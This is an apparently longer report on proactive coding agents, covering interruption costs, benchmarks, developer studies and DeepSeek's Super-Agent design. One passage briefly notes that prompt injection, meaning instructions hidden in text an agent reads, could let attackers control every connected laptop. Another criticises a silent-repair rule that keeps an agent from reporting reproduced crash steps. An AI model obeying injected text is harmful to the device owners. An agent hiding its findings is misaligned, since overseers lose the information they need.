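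A repeated alert about the same opportunity is labelled as a mistake, which is reasonable from a developer's point of view. The labels are partly a matter of opinion, though, and the system's scores on the coding events fell when a separate team labelled a sample. If 40% of interventions are useful, each useful one has to save more than two and a half times as much time as an average interruption takes for the interventions to save time overall.

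### Real bugs that nobody wants to hear about

A warning can be correct and still not be worth a developer's time. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 existing bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents running on ten models then searched the old code, a few files at a time. The best configuration found 20.8% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any configuration's reports matched one.

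A panel of language models, which Paina and colleagues checked against a human grader, still judged about 85% of the reports valid. The agents had found real bugs, but different ones from those the maintainers fixed. Compared with the maintainers' fixes, the agents' reports included more faults in arithmetic and comparisons, and fewer cases where the code failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to accept. The discount-code bug is closer to the second kind, so a support message may be a better lead than a search through the code.

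This affects which probability to use in the formula. If a useful report saves 40 minutes and the agent uses the 85% chance that the bug is real, the expected benefit is 34 minutes. If a report helps only when the maintainers would have fixed the bug anyway, which is true of about 7% of reports, the benefit falls to 2.8 minutes. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix 21–27% of the reported bugs within ten years. Even at 27%, the benefit is about 11 minutes, which is less than the 12-minute interruption in the earlier example.

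The 7% figure probably understates the agents' usefulness, because maintainers may have left some bugs unfixed only because they didn't know about them. But the number of bugs the agents reported also depended heavily on how Paina and colleagues asked. With a single plain request to audit each repository, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 bugs across all 20 repositories. Of those reports, 32% matched a maintainer's fix, but the model missed more than 99% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Searching a few files at a time produced 2,774 reports and found 7.6% of those bugs, but only 7% of the reports matched a fix.

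### Do any products make this decision?

In May 2026, Bui and Evangelopoulos checked the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and one reference design against five criteria:

1. The system works out the cost of interrupting, using the developer's current state.
2. It can identify something it could raise and choose to stay silent.
3. It changes what it shows, and when, in response to each developer's feedback.
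4. It observes at least three of the five kinds of events that a Level 3 agent would follow.
5. It can reach the developer without making them open a separate tool.

| System | Interruption cost | Silence | Feedback | Range of events | Reaches developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Background Agents | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
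| Google's Jules | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cursor Automations | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code routines | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| LangChain ambient agents (reference design) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A "no" means that no public description was found, so a product could have an undocumented feature that qualifies. All of these systems can contact a developer, but no deployed product has a documented way of calculating whether it should. LangChain's entry is an outline for developers to build from.

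Cursor released its coordinator agent after the audit. Including it would probably improve the results in the audit's feedback column but not in the first column. The audit is therefore slightly out of date on learning, but its main finding about interruption cost still applies to the coordinator agent. Li and colleagues' system chooses between intervening and abstaining at every event, but it is a research system.

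### Rules of silence that people write

The silence criterion is harder to apply than it looks in the table. A Cursor automation's prompt can tell it to do nothing about minor problems. An agent that finds a minor problem and follows this instruction seems to meet the criterion as Bui and Evangelopoulos word it, yet they give Cursor Automations a "no". Level 3 is stricter, because it requires the agent to weigh silence against its other options.

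Whether a written rule involves judgment depends on how much it leaves the agent to decide. An agent can follow "Never post after 6 p.m." without judgment, but to follow "Stay silent unless customers can't pay" it has to judge what a message means and how serious the problem is, even though a person chose the threshold. The same question applies to DeepSeek's rule about silent repairs for its Super-Agent. Neither of the first two rules lets the agent treat the same bug differently because the developer is busy, which is the judgment Bui and Evangelopoulos found missing.

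Horvitz thought designers or users could set the thresholds directly instead of having the software calculate expected utility, and LookOut let users do this. Any threshold implies a judgment about how the harm of an interruption compares with the benefit of a correct warning, even if nobody writes that judgment down. For example, a team that tells its agent to flag a problem only if it is at least 75% sure is acting as if an interruption does three-quarters as much harm as a correct warning does good.

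A simple rule may also work better than a poor estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared their cap on questions with a method that asks only when the expected value of the information exceeds a set threshold. Agents that could ask freely had an attention cost of 29.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30.7 for the method that estimated each question's value and 13.7 for the cap. The cap also lowered the task score from 49.4 to 44.7. The study tested one version of the estimation method, with simulated customers, but a team could reasonably start with a limit such as two unprompted messages a day while it tests whether its agent's estimates work better.

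### Scoring the agent's decisions

A completed task doesn't show whether the agent was right to start it, so Bui and Evangelopoulos propose three other measures. They haven't reported any results using these measures.

**Insight Decision Quality** (IDQ) measures whether the agent chose the right action at the right time. Human reviewers first decide on a reference action for each decision point. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1, with full credit for the reference action, partial credit for a reasonable alternative and penalties for interrupting needlessly or missing something. IDQ is the average over all T decision points:

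IDQ = (1/T) × the sum of S(aₜ, aₜ*, sₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action, aₜ* is the reference action, sₜ is the state of the developer and project, and S is the score.

This average can be misleadingly high when most events need no response. An agent that did nothing on Li and colleagues' coding events would be right on 1,285 of the 1,459, so its IDQ would be at least 0.88. A benchmark could avoid this by choosing a more even mix of decision points, but the score would then be a worse measure of how the agent performs on ordinary working days. Reporting missed opportunities and false interruptions separately would be clearer.

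**Context Grounding Score** (CGS) measures whether the agent based its messages on the right evidence. For each message, reviewers compare the agent's supporting facts, Gₜ, with a reference set, Gₜ*, using F1, which combines the share of the agent's facts that belong in the reference set with the share of the reference set that it found. The message scores zero if it makes a factual claim that the agent's evidence doesn't support:

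CGS = the average over shown messages of F1(Gₜ, Gₜ*) × faithful(mₜ, Gₜ)

The last term is 1 if the evidence supports the claims in message mₜ, and 0 otherwise. In the payment example, the reference set has five items: the release note, the affected code, the sprint ticket, the CI warning and the chat thread. If an agent cites four items and three of them are in the set, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The always-silent agent has no CGS, because it never shows a message.

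**Learning Lift** (LL) measures whether feedback improves later decisions. Two copies of the agent face the same later decision points, but only one may learn from the developer's earlier responses:

LL = IDQ(adapted) − IDQ(frozen)

If the learning copy scores 0.75 and the frozen one 0.65, the lift is 0.10. A negative lift means the agent learned the wrong lesson, perhaps by treating one dismissed message as a reason to stop reporting a whole class of bugs.

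### What the tests so far measure

Google has run a preliminary test of the step before interruption, finding out what matters, using 705 bugs and 1,178 code changes from its internal codebases. It assumed that when engineers file and fix several related bugs within a short time, the bugs are often part of one larger effort. For example, sandbox timeouts, configuration failures and unreliable network tests could all point to the goal of making the sandbox more reliable. This gives the test a reference answer without asking engineers about their goals.

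With one round of exploring the code, the agent's insights scored an average of 4.5 out of 5 for relevance. On complex problems, a correct insight appeared among the agent's top five suggestions 33% of the time after two rounds and 57% after three. Google says this proves that extra rounds help the agent find signals it missed at first. The improvement is large, but it comes from an initial sample at one company, and Google hasn't yet extended the test to public repositories. An agent with a correct insight in its top five could also show a developer four useless ones. Neither measure covers whether the agent chose a good moment to interrupt or stayed silent when it should have.

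An older benchmark, ProactiveBench, does include cases where silence is correct. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded the computer activity of people coding, writing or doing everyday tasks, and tested models on 233 events. A second model, trained on human judgments, predicted whether the user would accept each offer of help. GPT-4o detected 98% of the needs for help, but 52% of its offers were unwanted. When it could revise its offers after feedback from the second model, the unwanted share fell to 45%, but it detected only 57% of the needs. These models are now two years out of date. Li and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones still interrupt too much, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

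*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark also called PROBE, which is unrelated to Paina and colleagues' bug collection. Each of its 1,000 synthetic cases contains about 80 workplace documents with one hidden problem, such as an overdue review. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem and choose the one correct action from about 25. The best models of the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40%. Because every case contains a problem, the benchmark measures how well a model searches and acts but doesn't penalize an agent that always assumes something is wrong.

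*GameXpert-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same repair work with and without a list of the bugs. The models differed most when they had to find the bugs themselves, and even the strongest, Claude Opus 5, scored 39 out of 100 on the benchmark's strict score. Other benchmarks cover general computer use or conversation. *ProactBench* (2026), for example, classifies proactive behaviour by when it occurs in a conversation.

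Recorded events can't fully test timing, because a message from the agent changes what the developer does next. One alternative is to simulate the developer, but simulated developers may not react as real ones do. Bui and Evangelopoulos also suggest having an agent log what it would have done, without acting. LookOut had a simple version of this, in which users could keep it in manual mode and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Reviewers could then label the logged decisions using only the information available at the time. This would catch bad suggestions before they reached anyone, but it wouldn't show how much a real interruption disrupts a developer's work.

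## What experiments with developers found about unprompted help

Several research groups have tested how developers react when an unprompted assistant actually interrupts their work. These assistants all ran inside a code editor and commented on code the developer was already working on. An always-on agent usually runs elsewhere and delivers a pull request or a chat message, so some of the results apply to it better than others.

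### What an interruption costs a programmer

The baseline for these experiments is how long programmers take to recover when a colleague or a notification interrupts them. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues for recovery times of 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security work. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* gives 10–15 minutes to return to editing code and 30–45 minutes to recover the full context, but attributes these figures to *Breaking the Flow*, an experiment by researchers at Duke and Vanderbilt. Because the two summaries cite different sources for similar numbers and disagree about the upper end, the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the invented figures of 12 and 30 minutes in the earlier example about warnings were realistic.

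For *Breaking the Flow*, 20 participants wrote, read and reviewed code while the researchers interrupted them in six ways, some in person and some on screen. The participants rated the interruptions in surveys and wore wristbands that recorded physiological signs of stress. According to Vanderbilt University's *Software coders hate in person interruptions* (2025), participants hated the in-person interruptions, but the stress measurements didn't match their ratings. An agent that learns only from complaints and dismissals may therefore misjudge how its interruptions affect developers.

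The harm from an interruption also depends on its timing. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* describes an older experiment in which programmers especially disliked being interrupted while editing code (above all in several places at once), searching through it, or working out how data moves through a program. An interruption does less harm if the programmer can first reach a good stopping point.

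Programmers also interrupt themselves. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad et al., 2018) analysed 4,910 tasks by 17 developers and surveyed 132 professionals. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite the task data as evidence that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than interruptions from outside. Keeping an agent silent doesn't prevent self-interruptions if developers keep stopping their own work to check whether it has finished.

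### Productivity and preference

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions in a web-based editor. In one session, students had a chat assistant that only answered questions. In the other, the assistant also offered unprompted suggestions, such as a bug fix or a new feature, as one-line summaries that students could open. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks included extending a program for an online store and handling data with an unfamiliar library. The researchers counted how many test cases each student's code passed.

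Each student tried one of three versions of the unprompted assistant:

- **Basic:** It offered three suggestions once the student had been idle for 5 seconds, as long as 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat. If the student's code produced an error, it offered help immediately.
- **Preview:** It worked like the basic version but could also show a suggestion as a change to the student's own code.
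- **Persistent:** It waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, offered five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the instructions that guided the basic version.

| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. But only the unprompted versions could see the student's code, and one student called the ordinary chat assistant "pretty useless" because it couldn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra information rather than the unprompted suggestions. A prompted agent in 2026 can normally read the whole repository, so unprompted help could have a much smaller advantage over it.

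The preference for the basic version over the persistent one is stronger evidence, because both versions could see the code. Students still passed more tests with the persistent version than with ordinary chat, but fewer than half preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying. Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 compared with 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. The two versions differed in three settings, so the experiment can't show whether students minded the short wait, the longer list or the quality of the suggestions.

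Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, compared prompted and unprompted help more directly by giving three versions of their assistant the same model, GPT-4, and the same system prompt. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, one with each version, with up to 30 minutes for each. The prompted version responded only to chat messages and code comments. The first unprompted version could also send messages or edit the code in response to what the student did. The second added a visible cursor showing where the agent was working, a status label, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

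Students took just under 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between the versions, though some felt more efficient with the unprompted ones. Pu and colleagues still report greater efficiency, partly because students spent about 19 or 20 seconds interpreting each of the agent's responses with the unprompted versions, compared with 34.5 seconds with the prompted one. But many of the unprompted messages just acknowledged finished code and asked whether the student needed more help, which doesn't take long to read.

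Students felt more disrupted when the agent acted without a prompt. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 with the prompted version, 4.61 with the unprompted version and 3.78 when the unprompted agent was also visible. Pu and colleagues conclude that visibility reduced disruption, but the difference between the last two ratings wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.131). With only 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Eight students said that seeing the agent work helped them follow what it was doing, while others found its cursor distracting.

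### When developers accept help

Pu and colleagues also recorded what happened after each of 398 unprompted interventions. Students engaged with 53% of them, for example by replying or using the code, and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, meaning the student stopped to deal with the intervention, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

The agent often did well when it responded to something the student had just finished, such as running the program. It did worse when it had to guess what an action meant. Some students wrote comments as notes to themselves, which the agent treated as requests. Others selected code only to focus on it. The agent also offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that an idle student had little on their mind. Students said they were often thinking hard at those moments and wanted to try for themselves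 first.

Disruptions also varied with the stage of the work. Pu and colleagues counted 18 while students were writing new code, but only 4 while they were debugging. Students interacted with the agent more often when writing new code, but the rate of disruption was also higher, at about 4.7% of interactions compared with 1.5% during debugging. A student who has just seen an error message is often ready for help, although two students didn't want unprompted help even then.

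However, finishing a step isn't always a good signal to intervene. The agent intervened most often when a student completed a block of code, such as a loop or a function, and students ignored about half of those interventions. A programmer may finish a block every minute or two without wanting to stop.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested unprompted help on professional developers doing their own work. They added an assistant to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. Fifteen developers completed the study, using the editor on five working days in May and June 2025 for projects in 12 programming languages. The assistant offered at three points to suggest code improvements, and the developer could open the suggestions, dismiss the offer or ignore it.

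| Moment | Study | Share of interventions that developers engaged with |
|---|---|---|
| After changing several lines at once | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| After writing a comment | Pu and colleagues | 69% |
| After running the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| After committing code | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| After giving the AI an ambiguous instruction | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| After declining an edit by the AI | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

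The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Kuo and colleagues counted developers as engaged if they opened the suggestions, whether or not they used them.

Committing code means saving a set of changes to the project's history, usually at the end of a piece of work. Kuo and colleagues argue that developers are then in a frame of mind to review and have less to lose from an interruption. By contrast, developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one said these felt like "advertisement". But the offers differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, whereas after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down. Developers might have dismissed that offer an hour later too. The study shows which offers worked, but not how much of the difference was due to timing.

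Developers didn't necessarily trust the suggestions they opened. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the assistant summarised his commit and presented the summary as suggestions. Even so, 66% said unprompted suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly. The researchers didn't collect code, so they couldn't check whether it improved.

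Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took 45.4 seconds to interpret an unprompted suggestion and 101.4 seconds to interpret one they had asked for. Timing ended when the developer clicked "Accept" or "Copy", so the figures leave out suggestions that developers read and rejected. The unprompted suggestions were also more often patches that the editor could apply directly, while the requested ones included more example code that developers had to adapt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much unprompted suggestions disrupt developers.

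People used the assistant on 18 computers on the first day and 8 on the fifth. Engagement rates stayed steady, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the assistant remained useful after the novelty wore off. The rates could also have stayed steady because people who disliked the assistant stopped using it, leaving those who had engaged with it all along.

### Delays of about a second

Code completion is the most common kind of unprompted help. The editor predicts the next piece of code and shows it while the developer types. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested how long a completion tool should wait after the last keystroke. Nine regular users at an academic research centre tried the tool without a delay, then with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally with a delay that adapted to their responses. Each phase lasted at least two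 weeks.

To set the adaptive delay, the system calculated the share of suggestions that the developer had accepted in the previous minute:

delay = base delay × (1 − K × S)

S runs from −1 if the developer accepts no suggestions to +1 if they accept all of them, and it changes fastest around an acceptance rate of 15%. K limits how far the delay can move from its base. For a developer writing new code, the base delay was 1.1 seconds and K was 0.273, so the target delay was 1.4 seconds if they accepted no suggestions, about 1.17 seconds if they accepted 15%, and 0.8 seconds if they accepted all of them. The actual delay moved towards this target by at most 0.1 seconds a minute. Once a minute, a language model classified the developer as writing or debugging, and the base delay for debugging was 1.3 seconds.

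The system treated a minute without responses as an acceptance rate of zero, so a developer who had only been reading code would get a longer delay, as if they had rejected every suggestion.

| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Model calls per accepted suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 5.4 |

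With a delay, developers also rejected fewer suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too quickly to have read them. Such quick rejections made up 8.7% of all rejections when there was no delay, 1.3% with a fixed delay and 0.36% with the adaptive one.

Al Awad and colleagues say that their method cut wasted model calls by 75%. More precisely, it cut calls per accepted suggestion by about 74%. The fixed delay alone cut them by 68%, so a simple rule brought most of the benefit, as with Zhang and colleagues' cap on questions. The further improvement from adapting the delay is less certain. The p-value of 0.045 depends on treating more than 2,000 suggestions as independent, although most of them went to the same nine people. Those people also used the versions in the same order, so they may have become better at using the tool.

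In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the same researchers tested whether a tool could avoid making suggestions that developers were unlikely to accept. They trained a small classifier on 2,318 earlier suggestions, of which developers had accepted 426. It used signs such as typing speed, pauses and recent errors to predict whether the developer would accept a suggestion. If the predicted chance was low, the tool didn't call the language model. After the researchers added this filter, calls fell by about 35% and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

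The filter can't explain the whole rise. If 1,000 suggestions would have led to 184 acceptances, and the filter removed 350 that developers would have rejected anyway, the acceptance rate would be 184 out of 650, or 28.3%. The observed rate of 34.2% suggests that something else also changed, such as the developers' tasks or which of them used the tool most. The experiment still shows that a tool can decide roughly when to stay silent without reading any code.

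### From the editor to the pull request

A one-second delay doesn't matter for a pull request that someone will open the next morning. Acceptance rates for code completions don't apply to pull requests, because a developer can reject a completion just by continuing to type. Learning from each developer's responses should still be useful but would take much longer. Al Awad and colleagues' adaptive phase produced roughly 115 suggestions per regular user. An agent that sends a developer two pull requests every working day would need almost three months to get that many responses, and by then the developer may be working on something else.

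The advice to wait for a natural break fits both the editor studies and the older research on interruptions. It should also apply to chat messages and questions, which can interrupt a developer wherever the agent runs. An agent on a server can't see a commit until the developer pushes it to the shared repository, but it could hold a message until then. For pull requests, the timing of the notification matters more than the timing of the work, because an agent can finish a fix at 11 a.m. without disturbing anyone as long as it doesn't immediately tag the developer in Slack.

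Interruptions from an always-on agent may take longer to recover from than those in the editor studies. Pu and colleagues' unprompted versions intervened roughly ten times per program, and students still finished in about 17 minutes on average. If they had needed 10–15 minutes to recover from each intervention, they would have taken hours. They probably recovered quickly because the agent was commenting on the program they already had in mind. An always-on agent may ask about the checkout page while the developer is working on search, which is closer to a colleague's interruption. For such messages, the recovery times from research on human interruptions are probably a better guide than the seconds that Pu and colleagues measured.

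A pull request that waits in a queue avoids most of this disruption, but someone still has to review it. Suppose an unwanted message takes away 12 minutes of a developer's concentration, and an unwanted pull request takes 10 minutes to review at a convenient time. The queue then saves only 2 minutes. Developers may also need longer to judge a pull request than a suggestion in the editor, because they first have to work out what the code does and the reason for the change. The students' dislike of frequent suggestions should therefore extend to frequent pull requests, and could be stronger.

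The productivity gains are less likely to carry over. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks and told students what to build, so a suggestion that moved the program forward was probably welcome. An always-on agent often has to choose the task as well. Paina and colleagues' bug searches showed that it can find many real problems that maintainers wouldn't have fixed. The experiments also used models that are now at least one generation old. Newer models should make fewer of the mistakes that developers in Kuo and colleagues' study complained about, but they won't make developers less busy.

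The students in Pu and colleagues' study also worried about losing touch with their own code. Half of them came to rely on the agent to write it and acted more as reviewers, and several said that they understood the result less well or felt less ownership of it. This concern applies even more to always-on agents, because the students saw the code appear, while a developer who reviews an overnight pull request sees only the result. The evidence comes from interviews, though, and Pu and colleagues didn't test whether students could explain or change their programs afterwards.

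## How one agent runs many tasks over days: DeepSeek's Super-Agent

The assistants in these experiments each followed one person working on one program, but an always-on agent may have to track a dozen tasks for a whole team, some of which wait days for review. On 31 October 2026, DeepSeek published a design for such an agent, called Super-Agent. It is probably the most detailed public description of one so far.

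### Why the team wanted to hide the sessions

DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds the company's agent software, argues that models now need so little help with a single task that human attention has become the bottleneck. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 提出 Super-agent 架构设计*, a Chinese news report on the team's article, one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions. Each session has its own context, so a developer running five has to remember which one contains a change of plan and which is waiting for an answer.

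The team presents this number as its own observation, but it fits the research on interruptions. If five sessions each need an answer once an hour, and each switch takes 10 minutes to recover from, recovery takes up 50 minutes of every hour.

Super-Agent puts one agent between the developer and the sessions. Developers write to it in chat or in GitHub comments, and it matches each message to a task. In an example from HK01's *DeepSeek發佈Super-agent設計探索 AI指揮AI 智能體*, a developer chooses plan A in the chat and later asks for plan B in a comment on the pull request. The agent matches both messages to the same task and switches plans. The team also wants the agent to work on several tasks at once, find work by itself, stay online and recover from errors.

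The team warns that an agent that acts for everyone can waste everyone's attention. A message that takes one minute to read takes 20 minutes in total if 20 people read it. The manual's rule is to "take as little human attention as possible, and give as much value as possible" (Constantin, 2026, *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats*). According to Clubic's *Plus besoin de solliciter l'IA à chaque étape, DeepSeek expérimente un agent*, the agent therefore speaks only when someone has to act or can use the result, and its chat replies are limited to 100 words.

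### Three versions of Super-Agent

The name covers an internal system, a published design and a prototype that anyone can download, and they differ in important ways.

DeepSeek's engineers use the internal system in their own work. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*, it reproduces and fixes bugs, responds to code reviews and helps improve the company's agent software.

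The article explains the design and reports a preliminary experiment. According to 联合早报's *深度求索发布新架构 一个AI调度多个AI代理*, the team applied familiar ideas from computer systems, such as task scheduling, to agents. The team doesn't claim a new theory.

The public code works on one GitHub repository and can also listen to Feishu, a workplace chat app. It runs as a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, where developers can swap every capability, from models to storage. Constantin reports that the code differs from the internal version and that the team hasn't built some of the article's ideas yet. Coding agents wrote much of the public code, and the team warns that it may contain bugs.

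The public version is also more cautious. By default, it doesn't act on messages that aren't addressed to it and only records the ones it would have acted on, according to Help Net Security's *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (2026). Most of the press coverage was about an agent that submits fixes unasked, which a team won't get with the default settings.

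### One message, followed through the system

Suppose a support worker writes "the discount box is doing that thing again" in the team's chat. In the article's design, this message is a trigger, as are emails, calendar reminders and CI results. A program first checks the message against fixed rules, which can discard many irrelevant messages without using a model. A language model then reads each remaining message in context and judges whether it calls for action.

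The router is the part of the system that stays on. It receives messages, keeps track of all the tasks and assigns work. For a new bug, such as one with discount codes, it starts a worker, a separate session with its own context and tools. If another worker is fixing the payment tests, its thousands of lines of logs stay out of the first worker's context, where they could distract the model or crowd out something useful. A worker can also start subagents for parts of its task. APPSO's *刚刚，DeepSeek重磅发布全新Agent架构* (2026) adds that a lighter model may be enough for the router, because it mostly interprets messages and hands out tasks, while the workers need a stronger one.

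The worker reproduces the bug, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. It then reports to the router, which replies to the support worker in the original chat thread, so people always deal with the same agent.

The next day, a reviewer comments that the fix should cover gift cards too. The worker has subscribed to the pull request, so a program sends it the comment without a decision by the router. When the team removed these subscriptions in its experiment, the router had to make about 30% more decisions, and the system read 31.77 million tokens (short pieces of text) from its cache, up from 23.23 million (李, 2026, *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*). Cached text isn't free, but model providers usually charge less for it because they have already processed it once.

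Subscriptions could also leave the router with outdated information. If the support worker asks in the chat whether gift cards will work too, the router can answer correctly only if the worker that received the reviewer's comment has reported it or the router looks it up.

When messages that do need the router arrive in bursts, it handles several in one request. In a stress test, the team raised the rate from about one event a minute to about 40. The average request went from one event to 2.8 and took 3.9 seconds instead of 2.5, but the model time per decision fell from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. (A decision can take longer than a request, presumably because some decisions need several requests.) At 1.6 seconds per decision, the router can make about 37 decisions a minute, so 40 events a minute is roughly its limit if it handles requests one at a time. At 6.4 seconds per decision, it would fall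 behind at ten events a minute. Few software teams write 40 messages a minute, but a whole company might. The team lists scaling the router among its unsolved problems.

### Repairing bugs in silence

DeepSeek's engineers gave their internal agent a rule, described by APPSO as "silent reproduce and fix", for one of the company's user groups. When someone reports a bug or discusses a change, the agent works in the background to try to reproduce the problem, analyse the cause and find a fix. If it confirms the bug and the fix is fairly simple, it submits a pull request. Otherwise it says nothing in the chat.

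The team borrowed this idea from computer processors, which often start on instructions before they know whether the program will need them and throw away the results if it doesn't. It suggests the same approach for office work. An assistant that sees a meeting invitation could check the calendar, collect background material and draft a reply before the user has decided whether to go.

An agent that follows the silent-repair rule does the work before deciding whether to interrupt, so it has better information than Horvitz's calendar assistant, which had to decide before it had done much work. Suppose the support worker's message has a 0.5 probability of describing a real bug. That is below the 0.75 threshold for interrupting a developer during an outage in the earlier example. Once the agent has reproduced the bug, the probability is close to 1, and the developer hasn't had to spend any time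 on it.

The team pays for the computing used on attempts that the agent discards. If the agent looks into ten reports and finds a simple fix for three, it discards the other seven attempts. The expense may still be worthwhile. In Rhea's (2026) hands-on test of Super-Agent, *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, the model calls cost 3.99 yuan, or about 60 US cents. Even if every discarded attempt cost that much, seven would cost about $4, which is less than a few minutes of most developers' time.

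But reproducing a bug doesn't show that anyone wants it fixed, and the same is true of the bugs in Paina and colleagues' searches. Still, a complaint in a chat is better evidence that someone cares than a fault the agent found by reading code.

The rule also deprives developers of useful information about difficult bugs. Suppose the agent finds the exact steps that make the checkout page crash but can't find a simple repair. A developer would probably want those steps, since reproducing a crash can be the hardest part of fixing it. Under the rule, as APPSO describes it, the agent doesn't report them. When the agent doesn't respond, it's also hard to tell whether it missed the message, decided the problem wasn't a bug, or tried to fix it and failed.

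An agent that works silently can also duplicate what people are doing. In the example DeepSeek chose, colleagues were still discussing a solution in the group chat when the agent submitted its fix. If one of them had already started on a repair, the team would have ended up with two. A short note that the agent was looking into the bug would have prevented this, but it would also have interrupted everyone in the chat.

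The silent-repair rule does not depend on whether anyone is busy, but it reduces interruptions by ensuring that most of them come with finished work.

### Keeping a long task going

Most coding agents use a ReAct loop, in which the model reasons about the next step, calls a tool, waits for the result and reasons again. If the tool is a test suite that takes 20 minutes and a developer writes "leave the gift-card code alone" while it runs, the agent may not respond until the tests finish.

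The team's non-blocking version splits a slow call into a start command and a stop command. The start command immediately returns a note that the job is running, and the result arrives later as a new event. In the meantime, the agent can read the developer's message, stop the tests and change its plan. It also has to keep track of more, because if it edits the code while the tests are running, the results may apply to an earlier version. The team has built this loop into DeepSeek Harness but hasn't switched it on by default.

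Super-Agent's loop runs in the cloud and saves session state in a database, while the code and tools can stay on a developer's own computer. A small background program on that computer, called a daemon, carries out commands from the cloud and sends back the results, so the agent can use files that the developer hasn't shared yet. If the developer closes the laptop, the agent loses access to those files but keeps its record of the task, and it can continue when the laptop is back online. Teams can also connect cloud machines, which don't go to sleep.

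This arrangement makes the cloud service a valuable target. According to Clubic, the team warns that attackers could take control of every connected device by breaking into the agent's servers or through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. A shared agent connected to 20 laptops puts all of them at risk at once, rather than just the one laptop a single session would. The team is still looking for a way to let the agent use developers' passwords and keys without reading them.

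A task that runs for days can also stall without producing an error. A worker might run the same failing test all night, or tidy up the code around the checkout page and never get back to the discount codes. A watchdog, a separate session outside the main system, checks for technical faults, such as failed requests or a session that won't restore. It also uses a model to judge whether each worker is making real progress towards its goal, and intervenes if not. The second model in Claude Code's /goal command also checks the agent's work, but only when the agent is about to stop, so it wouldn't catch a worker that never gets that far.

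The watchdog's model can also make mistakes. Running the same test 50 times is wasteful if it always fails the same way, but it is a sensible way to investigate a test that fails at random. Neither experiment IT之家 describes measured how often the watchdog judges such cases correctly.

### What the experiment measured

The team tested the design on simulated messages from a group chat and GitHub. Each run contained about 300 messages, of which about 20 were requests for work. The team compared the full Super-Agent, the version without subscriptions, and a single session that could hand tasks to subagents, which it tested with two different prompts. It ran each set-up five times.

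| | Super-Agent | Single session, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks finished within | 12.4 minutes | Not reported by IT之家 or Clubic |
| 95% of the tasks finished within | 15.7 minutes | 29.5 minutes |
| Separate sessions for tasks | A worker for each task | None in five runs |

The single session did badly because it never delegated to subagents in five runs, despite an instruction in its prompt to use them when appropriate. It handled every request in its main conversation and interrupted its work for each new message. Since there were about 14 other messages for every request, most of these interruptions had nothing to do with its tasks.

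Queueing can explain much of the gap. Suppose three requests arrive together and each takes 10 minutes. One agent working through them in turn finishes them after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, while three workers finish all of them after about 10. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that parallel work is faster than a queue. It is weaker evidence that a router is better than a single session that delegates well. The team's second prompt could help settle that question if it made the agent delegate, but IT之家 and Clubic report a time only for the neutral prompt.

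As the result shows, a model that can delegate won't necessarily do so. Super-Agent avoids this problem by making delegation part of its structure. A longer instruction might also have worked, and would have taken much less work to build.

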